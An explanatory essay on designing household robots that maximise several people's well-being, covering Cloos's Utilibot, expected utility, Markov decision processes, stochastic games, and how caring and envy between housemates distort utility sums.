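# Robots that maximise the well-being of several people: utility, game theory and what multi-robot research offers

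## A robot that maximises one person's well-being

A welfare-maximising robot chooses the action with the highest expected well-being for the people it serves. The idea comes from machine ethics, a field in which computer scientists and philosophers study how to build machines that take moral considerations into account. It rests on utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. The designer of such a robot must decide how to measure a person's well-being and how to predict each action's effect on it. These two decisions settle most of the design when the robot serves only one person. With several people, the designer must also decide what the robot should do when an action that is good for one of them is bad for another.

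An early design of this kind was the Utilibot, a household robot. In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos (2005) set out three successive versions on paper. The first two serve a single user. The third adds another person, an addition Cloos describes in six sentences.

Cloos wanted such a robot because he was concerned about accidents. He cites a figure of 12 million nonfatal accidental injuries in the home each year, and names falls, poisoning, and fires and burns as the leading kinds of fatal accident. A robot that mops floors or boils water can cause any of these. The safety measures for the Care-O-bot, an existing home-care robot, included duplicate sensors, an assessment of what would happen if a system failed, and limits on its movements during certain tasks. Cloos considered this hard-coded safety, and wanted a robot that could work out the safest course of action in any task.

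### Utility and expected utility

To compare actions the robot needs numbers. Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a given person. Since an action rarely has one certain outcome, the robot multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an action $A$ is

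$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of an outcome if the robot does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The robot then does whatever has the highest expected utility.

Critics had doubted that a machine could follow utilitarianism. Some argued that the theory requires the action that will in fact have the best consequences, which nobody can know beforehand. Others argued that no computer could add up all the consequences of every action for everyone affected. Cloos replies that both objections confuse a criterion of right action with a procedure for making decisions. Utilitarianism defines what makes an action right, and the robot can use a separate method, expected utility, to choose what to do. This seems a good answer to the first objection. It helps less with the second, because the number of possible outcomes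 in a real house is still enormous. Cloos accepts this when he limits what the first version has to consider.

### What version 1.0 measures

In version 1.0, well-being means bodily health and survival. The user wears a wireless monitor (Cloos suggests one that NASA developed) that measures the heart's electrical activity, blood pressure, temperature, respiration and oxygen saturation. The robot works in a laboratory home with enough sensors to observe every state that matters to its decisions. Its chores are mopping the floor, making tea and cleaning the kitchen countertop. It also watches for emergencies such as heart attacks and strokes, and responds by calling the emergency services, giving the user aspirin and oxygen, and sending vital signs to the hospital.

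The robot has only one user because it needs a separate profile for each person it monitors, and Cloos wanted to debug one profile first. Cloos offers no moral argument for the restriction. The user fills in a medical questionnaire about past illnesses, medication, smoking and so on, and the robot then records vital signs for a short time to establish a baseline. As it observes the user, it adjusts its estimates of how likely that person is to fall ill or get hurt.

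The robot's decision-making software, which Cloos calls the Wellnet, has four modules. One of them, the User Network, models the user's health. It is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a table of its probabilities given its causes. One entry might be $P(\text{Stroke} \mid \text{Hypertension})$, the probability of a stroke in someone with high blood pressure. The starting figures come from medical experts, case studies and statistics, and are then adjusted to the user's profile. According to the figures Cloos uses, chronic blood pressure of 160/95 or above multiplies the risk of a stroke by four. The network also links the user's state at one moment to the state at the next, so the robot can estimate from the latest readings how the user's health is likely to change. In an emergency, the robot can use the network to calculate the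 probability of a stroke in a user who has had one before, has high blood pressure but no diabetes, feels numb, and shows a suspicious heart trace.

The Environment Network does the same for household hazards. Its entries include $P(\text{Fall} \mid \text{WetFloor})$ and the probability of poisoning given carbon monoxide in the air. The robot uses these probabilities to map where the dangerous products are in the house and how likely an injury is at each spot.

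The Decision Network joins the two and adds the actions the robot could take and the utilities of the states that might result. Utilities run from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. For example, if a body temperature of 108°F or more means death, it gets −1000, and a high fever of 104°F may get −800.

Cloos argues that this scale avoids arbitrariness, because optimal vital signs are the same across the species (a blood pressure of 120/80, for instance). That is plausible for the two ends of the scale. It is much less so for the middle, since nothing in physiology fixes a high fever at −800 and not at −400. The middle values matter, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes clear. The chance of rain is 60%, and a walker values staying dry with an umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0, and staying dry without an umbrella at 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected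 utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. Now change the three values to 4, 2 and 8. The order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella wins by 4.4 to 4. Someone therefore has to get the distances between outcomes right as well as their order, and for the Utilibot that someone is the designer. (Whether a distance on one person's scale equals the same distance on another's is a separate problem, which a robot with one user never meets.)

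### When to mop

Cloos describes mopping in more detail than any other chore. The robot should mop when the user is least likely to walk across the wet floor, and it can use the user's calendar and past movements to choose the time. Cloos gives no numbers for this decision, so the ones below are illustrative.

Suppose that mopping now is worth 20 to the user, and mopping later is worth 15 because the floor stays dirty for longer. If the robot mops now, there is a 2% chance that the user slips. If it waits until the evening the chance is 0.1%. A fall takes 800 off the value of the outcome. Then

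$$EU(\text{now}) = 20 - 0.02 \times 800 = 4$$

$$EU(\text{later}) = 15 - 0.001 \times 800 = 14.2$$

and the robot waits. The small loss from a dirty floor is certain and the large loss from a fall is improbable, but the formula puts both on one scale and the fall dominates.

The choice depends a lot on the −800 assigned to a fall. With these probabilities, mopping now is better if a fall is valued above about −263. At −200, for example, mopping now has an expected utility of 16 and mopping later 14.8. The probabilities matter just as much, and Cloos lets the robot reduce its uncertainty by asking the user whether she will be going into the kitchen in the next twenty minutes. With a fall valued at −800, the robot should mop at once if her answer brings the risk of a fall below about 0.7%.

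Some people would reject the sum because they think a serious injury deserves more weight than its probability gives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), includes this kind of risk-aversion among four challenges to the theory. Expected utility is still the prevailing account in that entry, and Cloos simply adopts it.

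### The planner

The mopping sum treats the decision as a single choice between two actions, but "later" stands for everything the robot will do between now and the evening. Its value depends on what the robot can still do when the evening comes. The fourth module, the Wellnet Planner, handles such sequences of actions by treating the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of one decision-maker that consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards.

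*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), an overview first published in 1999 to which Cloos refers his readers, explains the model with an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies the lab for one user. A state describes the whole situation at one moment: which of five places the robot is in, how tidy the lab is on a five-point scale, and the answers to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether mail is waiting. Actions have uncertain effects. For example, the robot might reach the next room in 90% of its attempts and fail to move in the rest. The state must include everything from the past that helps to predict the future, so the Utilibot's description of the present must include an earlier stroke.

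Such a model treats the user as part of the environment. Boutilier and colleagues call changes that the decision-maker does not control "exogenous events", and they include other agents' actions. A user's request for coffee is an event with a certain probability, like the arrival of mail. The Utilibot can treat the user's walk across the kitchen the same way, and the model does not need to represent what she is trying to achieve.

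What the planner produces is a policy, a rule that gives one action for every state the robot might enter. To find the best policy it needs the long-run value of each state, which in the usual formulation satisfies

$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')$$

Here $R(s)$ is the immediate reward for being in state $s$, $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The value of a state is its own reward plus the expected value of what follows if the robot acts as well as it can. Cloos's planner uses policy iteration. It starts with some policy, calculates the value of each state under it, and changes the action in every state where another action would do better. It repeats the last two steps until no action changes.

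The method is reliable, but the computation it requires grows quickly. The small office already has 400 states (5 × 5 × 2⁴), and each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number. Twenty such facts about a user's health give more than a million combinations, even without any facts about the house. Cloos admits that nobody could list every combination. He proposes grouping outcomes by their attributes, so that the designer can, for instance, add up the separate harms of a second stroke without assigning a utility to every mixture of symptoms. This makes the utilities easier to specify, but it does not reduce the number of states the planner has to handle.

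Rewards also determine how the robot handles conflicts between aims. In an emergency, finding the user or a telephone earns a high reward and every other state carries a large penalty, so that the robot does not take a cautious detour. While the robot is cleaning the countertop, food within reach of the spray carries a penalty, because someone may later eat it. The designer resolves such conflicts by choosing the rewards, and the planner works out which actions follow. This description is more accurate than Cloos's statement that the MDP allows the robot to resolve a conflict between speed and safety.

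The paper assigns utilities to outcomes on a health scale from −1000 to +1000 and rewards to states, but explains little about how the two should fit together. In a standard MDP, the designer supplies only the rewards and the algorithm computes the long-run values. The rewards would therefore have to reflect the health scale for the planner to maximise the well-being that the Decision Network describes.

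### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

Version 2.0 still has a single user but widens the idea of well-being from bodily health to felt experience. Utility now means pleasure and pain, as it did for the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Version 1.0 could rely on a monitor to measure utility, but version 2.0 relies partly on a questionnaire in which the user reports how healthy she feels. The robot now also promotes well-being directly, for example by suggesting exercise, reading e-books or listening while the user talks through her feelings.

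The robot must also allow for faulty sensors. The MDP then becomes partially observable, meaning that the robot does not know for certain what state it is in and bases its actions on a probability for each state. In one example from Boutilier and colleagues, the office robot's sensor detects waiting mail 92% of the time and reports mail in an empty box 5% of the time, so a report of mail raises the probability that there is some without making it certain.

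There are no test results for either version. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) reviewed 49 papers on machines that use some ethical theory. They class the Utilibot as a clear case of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. They found no evaluation of it and called the description "a realistic thought experiment". Over half of the authors they reviewed offered an informal evaluation or none. Still, version 1.0 is specific enough that an engineer could begin to build it or say where it would fail.

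In version 3.0, well-being means something close to happiness. Cloos reasons that much of human happiness depends on social relations, so the robot should include one more person in its calculations. He argues that considering two people's well-being requires a tool that can account for multiple agents, and version 3.0 therefore adds tools from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. He observes that research on multiple agents typically involves teams or swarms of robots that cooperate to reach a goal, and suggests that some of its advances "might be leveraged for calculating utility that involves the consideration of multiple people".

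Cloos gives no model of the second person, no algorithm and no test. He does not specify the game that the robot and the two people would be playing, or the result from multi-robot research that he had in mind. The second person's role is also unclear. If she matters because the user's happiness depends on her, she is one more influence on the user's utility, and the robot still has only that to maximise. If the robot serves her too, it has two utilities to maximise, and Cloos provides no way to choose between an action that raises one and an action that raises the other.

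## What a second person adds to the robot's model

In version 3.0 of the Utilibot, Cloos has the robot include "an additional person in its calculations". This could mean four things. The second person may be someone whose condition the robot tracks, another agent, someone whose well-being affects the user's, or someone with their own claim on what the robot does. Most housemates are all four, but a person can have any one of these roles without the others, and each role needs a different model.

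Suppose the user, Rosa, shares a house with Tom, who is in bed with flu. Rosa does not much care how he is, he is too ill to get up, and the robot has no instructions to look after him. The robot still has to track his infection because Rosa may catch it, so it models the flu as a hazard to her, much like carbon monoxide in the air.

A week later Tom is well again and keeps turning the hob back on after the robot has checked it. The robot must now predict what he does, but it doesn't need a record of his health.

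Rosa also has a sister abroad, and is unhappy whenever her sister is. The robot never observes the sister and can do nothing for her, but it can detect her effect on Rosa's well-being by asking Rosa how she feels.

Finally, suppose the designer has told the robot to serve both Rosa and Tom, but its battery will last for only one bedroom. Both people are out until the evening. Each places a fixed value on having their own room clean, does not care about the other's room, and will not do anything in response to the robot's choice. The robot only has to decide whose room to clean.

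Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes a similar hypothetical case, in which two residents of an assisted-living facility want the television remote at the same time. The robot gives it to one and explains to the other that he got to watch his favourite show the day before. To give that reason, the robot needs a record of who had the remote the previous day, so even a simple rule about taking turns adds something to the state.

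### One reward

The weakest model that might do is the one Cloos's planner already uses, an MDP with a single reward. Formally it is a tuple

$$(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$$

of states, robot actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The state can describe as many people as the designer likes. For this household it might be $s = (h_1, h_2, e)$, where $h_1$ is Rosa's health, $h_2$ is Tom's and $e$ is everything else in the house.

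Tom's flu is then part of $h_2$. His habit with the hob goes into the transition probabilities. If he turns it back on one time in five, the hob ends up on with probability 0.2 after the robot switches it off. The sister's effect on Rosa goes into Rosa's reward. The model does not separately represent Tom's claim to a clean bedroom, because $R$ is a single number and in Cloos's design it is Rosa's reward.

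The model assumes that everyone except the robot behaves according to fixed probabilities, given the state and the robot's action. Tom can therefore respond to the robot, for example by leaving the kitchen 70% of the time when it comes in, but that probability has to stay the same whatever policy the robot adopts.

### One reward for each person

To represent Tom's claim, the designer can keep the states, actions and transitions and give each person a reward function:

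$$(S, A, T, \mathbf{R}, \gamma), \qquad \mathbf{R} = (R_1, \ldots, R_N)$$

Researchers usually call this a multi-objective MDP, a term that also covers several objectives for one person, which could be speed and safety. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses the model for $N$ stakeholders, each with their own reward function. The stakeholders might be groups of citizens or people with an interest in a company. The robot is the only one making choices in this model. Its actions affect the people, but anything they do is still treated as part of the environment.

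A policy $\pi$ now has one value for each person, $(J_1(\pi), \ldots, J_N(\pi))$, where $J_i(\pi)$ is the total reward that person $i$ can expect under it. Suppose a clean bedroom is worth 10 to its owner and nothing to anyone else. Cleaning Rosa's room has the values (10, 0) and cleaning Tom's has (0, 10). Neither policy is better for both people, so telling the robot to maximise value no longer determines which one it should choose.

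The designer can restore a single answer by fixing a weight $w_i$ for each person and adding up:

$$r(s,a) = \sum_i w_i R_i(s,a)$$

As *FairDICE* (2025) notes, fixed weights turn the problem back into an ordinary one with a single reward, which any standard method can solve. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) reports some researchers' view that one reward is enough for every task, but replies that somebody must first specify the rule that turns several values into one. It adds that this is especially hard when the designer is a committee whose members want different things. A household can have the same difficulty. The survey proposes instead that the machine work out a set of candidate policies and let its users, such as Rosa and Tom, choose among them.

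Some rules also cannot be written as a single reward. Suppose the designer wants the worse-off person to do as well as possible. The robot could toss a coin to decide which room to clean, which gives Rosa and Tom an expected 5 each. By this rule the coin toss is better than either fixed choice, since each of those leaves someone with 0. A single reward cannot reproduce that ranking, because it gives the coin toss the average of the two fixed choices' values, and an average is never higher than both. With equal weights, for instance, all three options score 5, so the robot has no reason to toss the coin.

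*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves the general result that a rule that maximises the lowest value has no equivalent single reward unless the same person comes out lowest, or ties for lowest, under every policy. In that case the robot can maximise that person's reward. The version with a reward for each person can therefore express aims that the single-reward version cannot. Under either model, the designer still has to decide how to weigh people when choosing an aim.

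### People who choose

In both models so far, Tom is part of the environment. A stochastic game makes him a decision-maker. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953, and computer scientists also call it a Markov game. Bowling and Veloso (2011), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, define it as a tuple

$$(n, S, A_1, \ldots, A_n, T, R_1, \ldots, R_n)$$

with $n$ agents, a set of actions $A_i$ for each of them, and a reward function $R_i$ for each. The next state depends on the joint action, meaning what everyone does at that step: $T(s, a_1, \ldots, a_n, s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ when the agents do $a_1, \ldots, a_n$. Each agent tries to maximise its own long-run reward. With one agent, the game is an MDP.

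In Rosa and Tom's house $n$ is 3, because the robot is a player too. The definition of a stochastic game leaves the robot's reward to the designer, who still has to decide how much Rosa and Tom each count.

A second person changes what it means for a policy to be best. An MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy, but Bowling and Veloso point out that a stochastic game generally has no policy that is optimal whatever the others do. Their example is robot football, where passing may be right only if the goalkeeper is about to move to block a shot and no defender will intercept the pass. The robot can instead look for a best response, a policy that is optimal given particular policies for everyone else.

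If those other policies are fixed, the best response is easy to describe. Suppose that in state $s$ Tom takes action $b$ with probability $\pi(b \mid s)$, and leave Rosa out for simplicity. The robot can average over what Tom might do:

$$T'(s,a,s') = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, T(s,a,b,s')$$

The reward averages in the same way, and the result is an ordinary MDP. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the optimal policy of that MDP is the robot's best response. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) describes the other agents in such a case as "stationary noise". The robot can then treat Tom as a random part of its environment, like a door that sometimes sticks.

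It goes wrong when Tom's policy changes because the robot's has. Suppose the robot has mopped every morning for a month. During the time the floor takes to dry, Tom has come into the kitchen on 60% of mornings, and he has been there on 10% of evenings at the matching hour. Anyone who crosses a wet floor has a 3% chance of falling, and a fall costs 800, as in the earlier mopping example. The expected losses are

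$$\text{morning: } 0.6 \times 0.03 \times 800 = 14.4$$

$$\text{evening: } 0.1 \times 0.03 \times 800 = 2.4$$

and the robot moves its mopping to the evening. But Tom was coming in the mornings because the robot was there and would fetch things for him from the top shelf. He learns the new timetable and starts coming in the evenings. The expected loss goes back up to 14.4. If the robot now collects another month of data, mornings will look safe, and it will switch back.

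The 10% figure was accurate only while the robot mopped in the morning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes the general problem. When the other agents' policies change between episodes, the robot's transition probabilities and rewards change too. A standard learning method such as Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action from experience, is then no longer guaranteed to settle on the right answer. According to the same work, running a single-agent method anyway is still the most widely used shortcut in practice. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists it as one of two options for an agent that does not know the others' policies, the other being to learn them.

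An MDP can still work when Tom reacts to the robot. If he walked in whenever he saw the robot in the kitchen, the robot could include its own location in the state, learn how often he follows it, and find that no hour is safer than another. If he decides where to go by looking at the last seven days, the robot can add those days to the state. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* shows that when everyone else uses a fixed length of history, the robot needs no more history than they do to respond as well as possible. If the robot cannot observe what Tom remembers, it faces the partially observable kind of MDP that Cloos proposed for faulty sensors.

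Nobody knows exactly how Tom learns, though a designer who did could in principle keep treating him as part of the environment. The robot has data on how Tom behaved under timetables it has tried, but it needs to predict what he would do under a new one. Game theory offers a way to work this out from what Tom wants.

### How fast the model grows

More people also mean more states. If each person has ten possible health states, two people have 10 × 10 = 100 joint states and five people have 10⁵ = 100,000. Adding the states of the building multiplies these figures again. With the small office that Boutilier and colleagues used as an example, which has 400 states, the total for five people is 40 million. In a stochastic game, the actions multiply as well. If the robot has ten actions and two people have five each, there are 10 × 5 × 5 = 250 joint actions in every state.

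The description of the model can avoid much of this growth. For each robot action, a full table of how two people's health changes needs a probability for every pair of joint states, which is 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. If Rosa's health and Tom's change independently, two separate 10 × 10 tables are enough, with 200 entries in total. For five people, separate tables reduce the number of entries from ten billion to 500.

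People who share a house usually affect each other in only a few ways. If infection is the only one, the robot needs two tables for Tom, one for when Rosa is infectious and one for when she is not. It also needs two for Rosa, which makes 400 entries in total. The Utilibot's Bayesian networks suit this approach well. Cloos already wanted a separate profile for each person, and the designer would draw an arrow from one profile to the other only where one person's condition affects the other's.

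This makes the model easier to write down and to estimate from data. Whether it makes planning easier depends on what the robot does. If the robot only gives medication reminders through a speaker beside each bed, and its objective is a sum of separate rewards for each person, it can plan for each person separately. Five people then need 5 × 10 = 50 states instead of 100,000. But a robot with one body cannot attend to Rosa's stroke and Tom's fall at the same moment, so what it should do for Rosa depends on how Tom is, even if their health is unconnected. An exact plan then has to consider the combinations of their states.

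### Does counting two people require game theory?

Cloos argues that the robot needs game theory because happiness is social, so a second person must count, and counting two people requires a multi-agent tool. The social nature of happiness gives the robot a reason to keep track of Tom for Rosa's sake, but not a reason to serve him. A utilitarian can argue more directly that the robot should serve Tom because everyone an action affects should count.

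The claim that two people's well-being requires a multi-agent tool is the weak point, and an early program called Jeremy is a good test of it. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe it as an implementation of hedonistic act utilitarianism, which counts well-being as pleasure minus displeasure. A human user types in the possible actions and the names of the people each would affect. For each person the user picks one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure, which Jeremy scores from 2 down to −2, and one of three likelihoods, which it scores as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two, adds up the results over all the people, and recommends the action with the highest total. (The Andersons' fuller formula also multiplies by how long the pleasure lasts. This simplified version leaves duration out.)

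Say the robot could play the radio in the kitchen. Rosa would very likely find this very pleasurable, and Tom is somewhat likely to find it somewhat displeasurable. If the radio stays off, Rosa will very likely be somewhat displeased and Tom somewhat pleased. Then

$$\text{radio on: } (2 \times 0.8) + (-1 \times 0.5) = 1.1$$

$$\text{radio off: } (-1 \times 0.8) + (1 \times 0.8) = 0$$

and Jeremy recommends the radio. It has considered two people's well-being, and could consider twenty people's, with multiplication and addition. Anderson and colleagues did go on to reject the theory behind the program. Their complaint was that it can allow a violation of one person's rights for the sake of a greater total, which is an objection to how it weighs people. They had no difficulty in including several people.

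Cloos comes close to making the same point. Earlier in the paper, he describes utilitarianism as a literal procedure: list the actions, calculate the utility of each one's consequences for every person affected, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total. He doubts that any agent could do this for everyone, but says that a decision network captures the main idea. This procedure involves no game. The slip may come from the word "agent". Cloos says a home is difficult for a robot partly because it often contains multiple agents, which he explains as the robot having to account for multiple people. It is easy to confuse a person whose well-being counts with a person whose choices the robot must anticipate, since they are usually the same person.

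Jeremy makes a single decision at a time, whereas a household robot has to plan sequences of decisions. The MDP with a reward for each person handles sequences, and it doesn't involve a game either.

A better objection is that Jeremy relies on its user to predict what other people will do. Suppose Tom would probably walk in and switch the radio off. Rosa is then not very likely to enjoy it, so her likelihood drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the total for playing the radio becomes 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and Jeremy recommends leaving it off. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the user had to foresee what Tom would do. A robot has no user to fill in the form, so it has to predict Tom's response itself. When his response depends on what he expects the robot to do, the prediction may well require game theory.

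The claim therefore holds when one person's actions depend on what the robot or another person does, and the robot cannot capture this dependence in a fixed rule. For example, Tom adjusts what he does as the robot's timetable changes. Similarly, Rosa and Tom each grit the icy front step only if they think the other has not, so the robot cannot predict whether the step is safe by studying either of them alone.

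This condition has little to do with how many people the robot serves. The one-user robot of version 1.0 times its mopping by asking Rosa whether she is about to use the kitchen. If she dislikes the noise, she may learn to say yes even when she isn't, so the robot faces a strategic problem with only one person's well-being at stake. A robot that sets the heating overnight for five sleeping people can weigh their comfort without game theory.

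## When one person's well-being depends on another's

Rosa's well-being can depend on Tom in three ways, and the designer has to model each of them differently.

Tom may change the conditions Rosa lives in. If he plays music at midnight, the noise keeps her awake whether or not he enjoys it, just as it would if a neighbour played it. The robot can record the noise as part of the state and lower Rosa's reward when it occurs.

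Rosa may also care how Tom is, worrying when he is ill and feeling better when he recovers. If she envied him, his good fortune would make her feel worse. In both cases Tom's well-being itself affects her, so the formula for her utility needs a term for his.

Finally, the two may have a friendship that is good for each of them, since they eat together and have someone to talk to. Some evidence suggests that this matters a good deal. According to PsyPost (2017), the economists Shawn Grover and John Helliwell found in two British surveys, of about 30,000 and more than 328,000 people, that married people were more satisfied with life than single people. Those who considered their spouse their best friend reported even greater well-being. Contented people may also find it easier to make friends of their spouses, so the friendship may not explain the whole difference. The robot can count Rosa's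 enjoyment of Tom's company as part of her own well-being, just as it would count her enjoyment of a warm room.

Only caring and envy make one person's utility depend directly on another's. To model them, the designer first needs a measure of private well-being, which is how well a person's life goes apart from what they feel about how others fare. Rosa's broken sleep and pleasant dinners are part of her private well-being, but her worry about Tom's flu is not. In *Human Compatible*, a book on how to keep AI systems under human control, Russell (2019) divides people's preferences in the same way, and mentions considerable dispute about whether anyone can separate the two kinds neatly.

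### Two utilities that depend on each other

Suppose Rosa and Tom have shared the house for years and become friends. Let $w_1$ be Rosa's private well-being and $w_2$ Tom's, and let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be their utilities. In a simple model of interdependent utility, each person's utility is their private well-being plus some multiple of the other's utility:

$$U_1 = w_1 + aU_2, \qquad U_2 = w_2 + bU_1$$

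Here $a$ is how much Rosa cares about Tom and $b$ is how much he cares about her. In this example, $w_1 = 10$, $w_2 = 4$, $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, so Rosa cares more about Tom than he does about her.

Rosa's utility depends on Tom's, which depends on hers, so the robot cannot calculate either one first. It can start from private well-being and keep correcting. If it puts 10 and 4 into the right-hand sides, the equations give 12 and 6. Putting those in gives 13 and 6.4, and then 13.2 and 6.6. The corrections shrink, and the utilities settle at 13.33 and 6.67. Substituting one equation into the other gives the same answer directly:

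$$U_1 = \frac{w_1 + a w_2}{1 - ab} = \frac{12}{0.9} = 13.33, \qquad U_2 = \frac{w_2 + b w_1}{1 - ab} = \frac{6}{0.9} = 6.67$$

The denominator is $1-ab$ because a change in Rosa's well-being affects Tom's, which in turn affects hers. If Rosa's private well-being rises by 1, Tom is happier by 0.2, which makes Rosa happier by a further 0.1. That 0.1 affects Tom in the same way and adds another 0.01 to Rosa's well-being. The total effect on Rosa is $1 + ab + (ab)^2 + \ldots$, which adds up to $1/(1-ab)$, or about 1.11.

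When two people care about each other, the series has a finite total only if $ab$ is below 1. Suppose instead that $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. Each trip round the loop doubles the effect, and the corrections take the two utilities from 10 and 4 to 18 and 14, then to 38 and 22, and on without limit. The formula still gives an answer, −18 and −14, but it makes no sense, because it implies that two people who love each other and whose own lives are going well are miserable, and that any improvement in either life lowers both utilities. If $ab$ is exactly 1, the formula divides by zero.

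In *Affective interdependence and welfare*, Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023) call the condition $ab < 1$ "non-reinforcing mutual affection". The condition also holds when one person likes the other and is disliked in return, because $ab$ is then negative. The step-by-step corrections settle only if $ab$ is also above −1. For example, with $a = 2$ and $b = -1$ the equations have one solution, 6 and −2, but corrections from any other starting point swing more and more widely. If Rosa were slightly wrong about how happy Tom is, her error would then grow as the two reacted to each other.

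With more than two people, the limit depends on how much everyone cares about everyone else. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) uses the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to study when such a system gives each person a definite utility for every way of dividing up goods. Roughly, the theory requires that, for some choice of scales, the combined effect of everyone else's utility on each person is less than 1. Suppose that five housemates each care 0.2 about each of the other four. The combined effect is 0.8, so each person has a definite utility. At 0.3 the combined effect is 1.2 and the utilities grow without limit. Any two of these people on their own would still be far below the limit, with $ab = 0.09$, so a designer who tests the model only on pairs could miss the problem.

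Russell avoids the loop by letting each person care about the other's private well-being, so that $U_1 = w_1 + a w_2$ and $U_2 = w_2 + b w_1$. The utilities are then 12 and 6, and they stay finite however much each person cares about the other. This version suits someone who wants Tom to be healthy and comfortable, while the version with the loop suits someone who wants him to be happy whatever his happiness depends on, including her own happiness.

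### Counting the better-loved person more

A designer might now tell the robot to maximise the sum of the two utilities, which is one of several possible rules. In terms of private well-being, that sum is

$$U_1 + U_2 = \frac{(1+b)\,w_1 + (1+a)\,w_2}{1-ab} = 1.33\,w_1 + 1.67\,w_2$$

Tom's well-being enters the sum twice, once as his own and again as something Rosa cares about. It counts for more than Rosa's because she is fonder of him than he is of her. Suppose the robot can add either 5 units to Rosa's private well-being or 4.5 to Tom's. Helping Rosa raises the sum by 6.67 and helping Tom raises it by 7.5, so the robot helps Tom, although Rosa would have gained more.

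Russell's version without the loop has the same fault. Its weights are 1.2 and 1.5, which are in the same ratio as 1.33 and 1.67, so the robot makes the same choices. Heifetz and colleagues show that, for any number of people, a planner who adds up interdependent utilities of this linear kind is adding up private well-being, with weights that depend on who cares about whom.

If Rosa and Tom cared about each other equally, the robot would give them equal weight. It would still be unfair to a lodger who had no such ties to them, because the lodger's weight would be 1 while theirs would be higher. A person can even get extra weight from a stranger. Suppose Rosa cares 0.5 about her sister, and her sister cares 0.6 about a colleague. The colleague's well-being has a weight of 0.3 in Rosa's utility, although Rosa may not know he exists. Heifetz and colleagues use a similar case to argue that the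 solved equations are not always the most natural description of what people care about.

The effect is easier to judge when the robot has something to divide. Suppose it has 90 free minutes a day, and that each person's private well-being is the logarithm of the minutes they receive, so every extra minute is worth less than the one before. With the same $a$ and $b$ as before, the best division depends on what the robot maximises:

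| The robot maximises | Minutes for Rosa | Minutes for Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa's utility | 60 | 30 |
| the sum of private well-being | 45 | 45 |
| the sum of utilities | 40 | 50 |
| Tom's utility | 15 | 75 |

The first row is one way to read Cloos's version 3.0. The robot serves only Rosa, and Tom gets 30 minutes because she cares about him. If the robot had been giving Rosa 72 minutes and Tom 18, switching to 60 and 30 would make both of them happier. Moving any more time from Rosa to Tom would make her less happy.

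A robot that serves both of them and adds up their private well-being gives them 45 minutes each. If it adds up their utilities instead, Rosa, who would have liked 60 minutes, gets only 40 because she is the more affectionate of the two.

Russell illustrates this result with two people, Alice, who is selfish, and Bob, who cares about her. A robot that maximises the sum of their utilities will typically leave Bob with less private well-being than Alice, which may look unfair. Russell replies that Bob would be at peace with the outcome and would even resist a transfer of resources from Alice to himself.

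In this model that reply seems wrong. Suppose Alice and Bob share the 90 minutes and Bob cares 0.5 about Alice. The robot gives Alice 54 minutes and Bob 36, but Bob would most like to have 60. Such a conflict is general, because where the sum is at its highest, a very small transfer of time leaves it unchanged, so whatever Alice loses Bob must gain. Russell's other example, in which Alice is Bob's newborn daughter, is more persuasive because a parent wants the baby to have most of the help. But even if Bob cares 2 about her, he would give her 60 minutes and the robot would give her 67.5.

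### Envy

When people dislike each other's good fortune, a robot can raise the sum of their utilities by harming one of them. Suppose four people share a house. Three of them envy the fourth, and each one's utility is their private well-being minus half of hers. Her utility is just her own well-being. If she gains 10 units of well-being, her utility rises by 10 and each of the others loses 5, so the sum falls by 5. Likewise, a robot that lowers her well-being by 10 units raises the sum by 5, even though the other three are no healthier, safer or more comfortable than before.

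Russell calls preferences of this kind negative altruism, and thinks that they come less often from malice than from envy and pride, the unhappiness or pleasure people take in being worse or better off than someone else. In a simplified formula, Rosa's utility is

$$U_1 = w_1 + C w_2 - E(w_2 - w_1) + P(w_1 - w_2) = (1 + E + P)\,w_1 + (C - E - P)\,w_2$$

where $C$ is how much she cares about Tom, $E$ is her envy and $P$ her pride. If envy and pride together are greater than $C$, the number in front of $w_2$ is negative and she is happier when Tom is worse off, just as a malicious person would be.

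Russell also discusses positional goods, such as houses and Olympic medals, which people value partly because others lack them. Being served first by a household robot would be another, since only one person can be first. If Rosa and Tom both care about that, the robot cannot please one without displeasing the other. Russell's later chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* includes both relative preferences of this kind and the preferences of evil individuals in a list of open problems for machines that affect several people.

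### What to leave out

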